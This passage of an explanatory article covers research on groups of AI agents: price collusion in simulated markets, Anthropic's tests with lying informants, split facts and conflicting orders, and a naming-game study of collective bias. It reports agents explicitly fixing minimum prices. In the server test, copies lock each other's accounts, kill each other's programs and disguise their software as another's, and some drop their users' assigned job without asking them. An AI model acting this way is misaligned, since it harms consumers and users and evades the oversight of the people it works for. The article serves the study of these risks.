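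In another test, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't message each other directly, they still matched prices to the penny through a public list, somewhat as petrol stations with pricing software did. Matching prices alone is weak evidence of collusion, because competition also pushes sellers towards the same price. Struski and colleagues add that even high prices may not show collusion if agents don't reliably reach the competitive price. The explicit agreement on minimum prices is much stronger evidence of collusion than either matching or high prices.

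Copies of one model can also work well together if the task suits them. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while separate agents that searched assigned parts of the code found 21 using about a quarter as much computing. Within those assigned parts, the two methods were about equally efficient. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both was worthwhile. But in this task, an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil the other agents' work.

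### Lying sources, unshared facts and conflicting orders

Anthropic also tested tasks in which agents depended on each other. In one, an agent had to rely on four scripted informants, one of whom lied at a fixed rate, to make decisions such as choosing between routes. The informants' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict the honest reports, but Anthropic did not warn the agent that anyone might lie.

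A second task split the facts among four agents. For example, all four might know that Maria has more experience than Tom, but only one knows that Maria faked a reference. If they discuss mainly what they all know, they will hire Maria. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. With most of the models, groups were right only 17–36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer.

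In the third task, three copies of a model worked on the same server. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's programs, and disguised their own software as somebody else's.

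The table compares Claude models on these tasks and on the game-building project. A merged change is one that has become part of the shared program.

| Task | Less successful models | Most successful model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a game with up to 80 agents | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6: few changes merged | Sonnet 5: high share merged, even in shared files |
| Decisions with one lying informant | Sonnet models: accuracy fell to 62% | Mythos 5: about 85% |
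| Facts split among four agents | Most models: 17–36% correct | Mythos 5: about 85% |
| Conflicting orders on one server | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6: most runs ended by force or not at all | Mythos 5: 98% ended in a truce |

Newer models often did better, so the older models' failures are not necessarily permanent features of all-agent groups. But progress was uneven. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes in the game project mainly because each agent kept to its own files, which avoids conflicts but gives up much of the benefit of working together.

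The 98% figure also measures only how the conflicts ended, not how much damage they caused. In some Mythos 5 runs, an agent first locked the others out and later reversed this. Stronger models can do such things faster. In several other runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict peacefully with a contest to see which language produced the fastest program, but the losers gave up the job their users had given them, and nobody asked those users.

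Anthropic did not test groups of people on the same tasks, or groups that mixed people with agents or Claude with other companies' models. Thirty programmers would probably not pick the same branch name 18 times. It is much less clear that people would do better than agents when the facts are split among them, because human groups are known to make the same mistake. People given contradictory orders also get into fights, though most would probably talk to a colleague before disguising a program as that colleague's work.

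### How a group can depart from what its members prefer

Identical agents may at least seem easy to test, since checking one would appear to be enough. A study published in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* shows why it isn't. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, the preprint of that study, had agents play a naming game:

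1. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without knowing the other's choice.
2. Both gain points if the words match and lose fewer points if they don't.
3. Each agent remembers its last few meetings, and the game continues with another random pair.

No agent has the goal of making the whole group agree, but the group nearly always settles on one word. The experiments used pairs of words that might reveal a social bias, such as "man" and "woman", and each group used one of four models.

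Groups often settled on a different word than a single agent's first choice would suggest. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of them favoured "African". Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Sometimes the group strengthened an existing preference.

A group can settle on a word that most of its members did not choose at first, because the outcome also depends on how readily agents switch after a mismatch. If 60% of agents start with word A but switch more readily than those who start with word B, the group can settle on B. Testing a single agent's first choice would have predicted A.

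Chance has less influence on the result in a larger group. If each agent's first choice is like a coin toss, the share choosing A typically differs from half by about 10 percentage points among 24 agents, but by only half a point among 10,000. A chance early lead can therefore decide the result in the small group, whereas even a slight tendency to switch towards B can decide it in the large one. In the GPT-4o example, "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest groups shown, rising to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the groups grew.

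The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Quadir, in an account of the study from City St George's, University of London, reports that the researchers studied groups of up to a million agents. They measured how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, and simulated large groups from those probabilities instead of running a language model a million times. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models.

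*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly the majority's opinion influenced agents in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, this influence was the same or slightly stronger, while the agents' own leaning towards one opinion tended to be weaker. This suggests that larger groups are at least as likely as smaller ones to end up with an opinion their members would not have chosen alone.

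The naming game is artificial, and picking one word over another harms nobody. "Misalignment" here means a mismatch between single agents and their group, not that agents acted against people's wishes. But the finding means that a company planning to run 10,000 agents can't rely on tests with one or 20. A monoculture is also riskier because the outcome in large groups is certain, so separate groups built from the same model would all reach the same bad result.

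### Could more varied agents do the job of people?

The obvious way to avoid this sameness is to mix different models. In the naming game, groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", so a mixed group might not have a fixed result. Flint and colleagues have not tested one, but Quadir reports that they consider it a next step. In Saxena and colleagues' market, mixing models made results more varied, with a bubble in about half the runs. The studies of multiple-choice answers also found that models from different companies share many of their mistakes.

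This unpredictability makes it harder to decide whether to approve a system. If a mixed group produces a bubble 52% of the time, a single trial will show no bubble 48% of the time, while five independent trials will all show none less than 3% of the time. Mixed-model groups therefore need repeated tests, each long enough for late bubbles to appear.

Giving agents different roles made little difference in Anthropic's game-building project. The games were bad whether Anthropic simply told the agents to form teams, gave them a list of specialised teams, or set up a hierarchy with one agent as chief executive. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, so this does not rule out a benefit from giving different roles to different models.

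Different knowledge is a more promising source of variety, and Anthropic expects it to make agents in real use less alike than those in its tests. But for a group to benefit, the agent with the decisive fact has to mention it, and the others have to change their minds. The four agents with different facts about a decision had this kind of variety, and most models failed to use it. Small random differences between copies don't seem to be enough either. In nearly all of Saxena and colleagues' single-model markets, the copies made somewhat different forecasts, yet most models either always produced a bubble or never did.

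Some problems can be solved even when all the agents are identical. If 100 agents each ask for a place 30 times a second, they send 180,000 requests a minute. Limiting each agent to one request a minute reduces that to 100. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on such rules themselves, but warns that this depends on how readily the model cooperates.

The conflict on the server is the strongest case for involving a person. Three users had given incompatible orders, and no mixture of models could have worked out which programming language the program's owner wanted. Some of the agents eventually stopped and asked for a human to decide. The owner could have settled the conflict in one sentence, but would have been supervising the agents rather than programming alongside them.

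Almost no experiments have tested whether adding people to such groups would help. Saxena and colleagues' market would be a good place to start, since researchers could give one or two of its six seats to people. Those people might easily join in a bubble, since human groups produced bubbles in five of six markets. But they might also refuse to follow a trend that every agent is following. An experiment could measure how often that happens and whether one or two such people are enough to stop a bubble.
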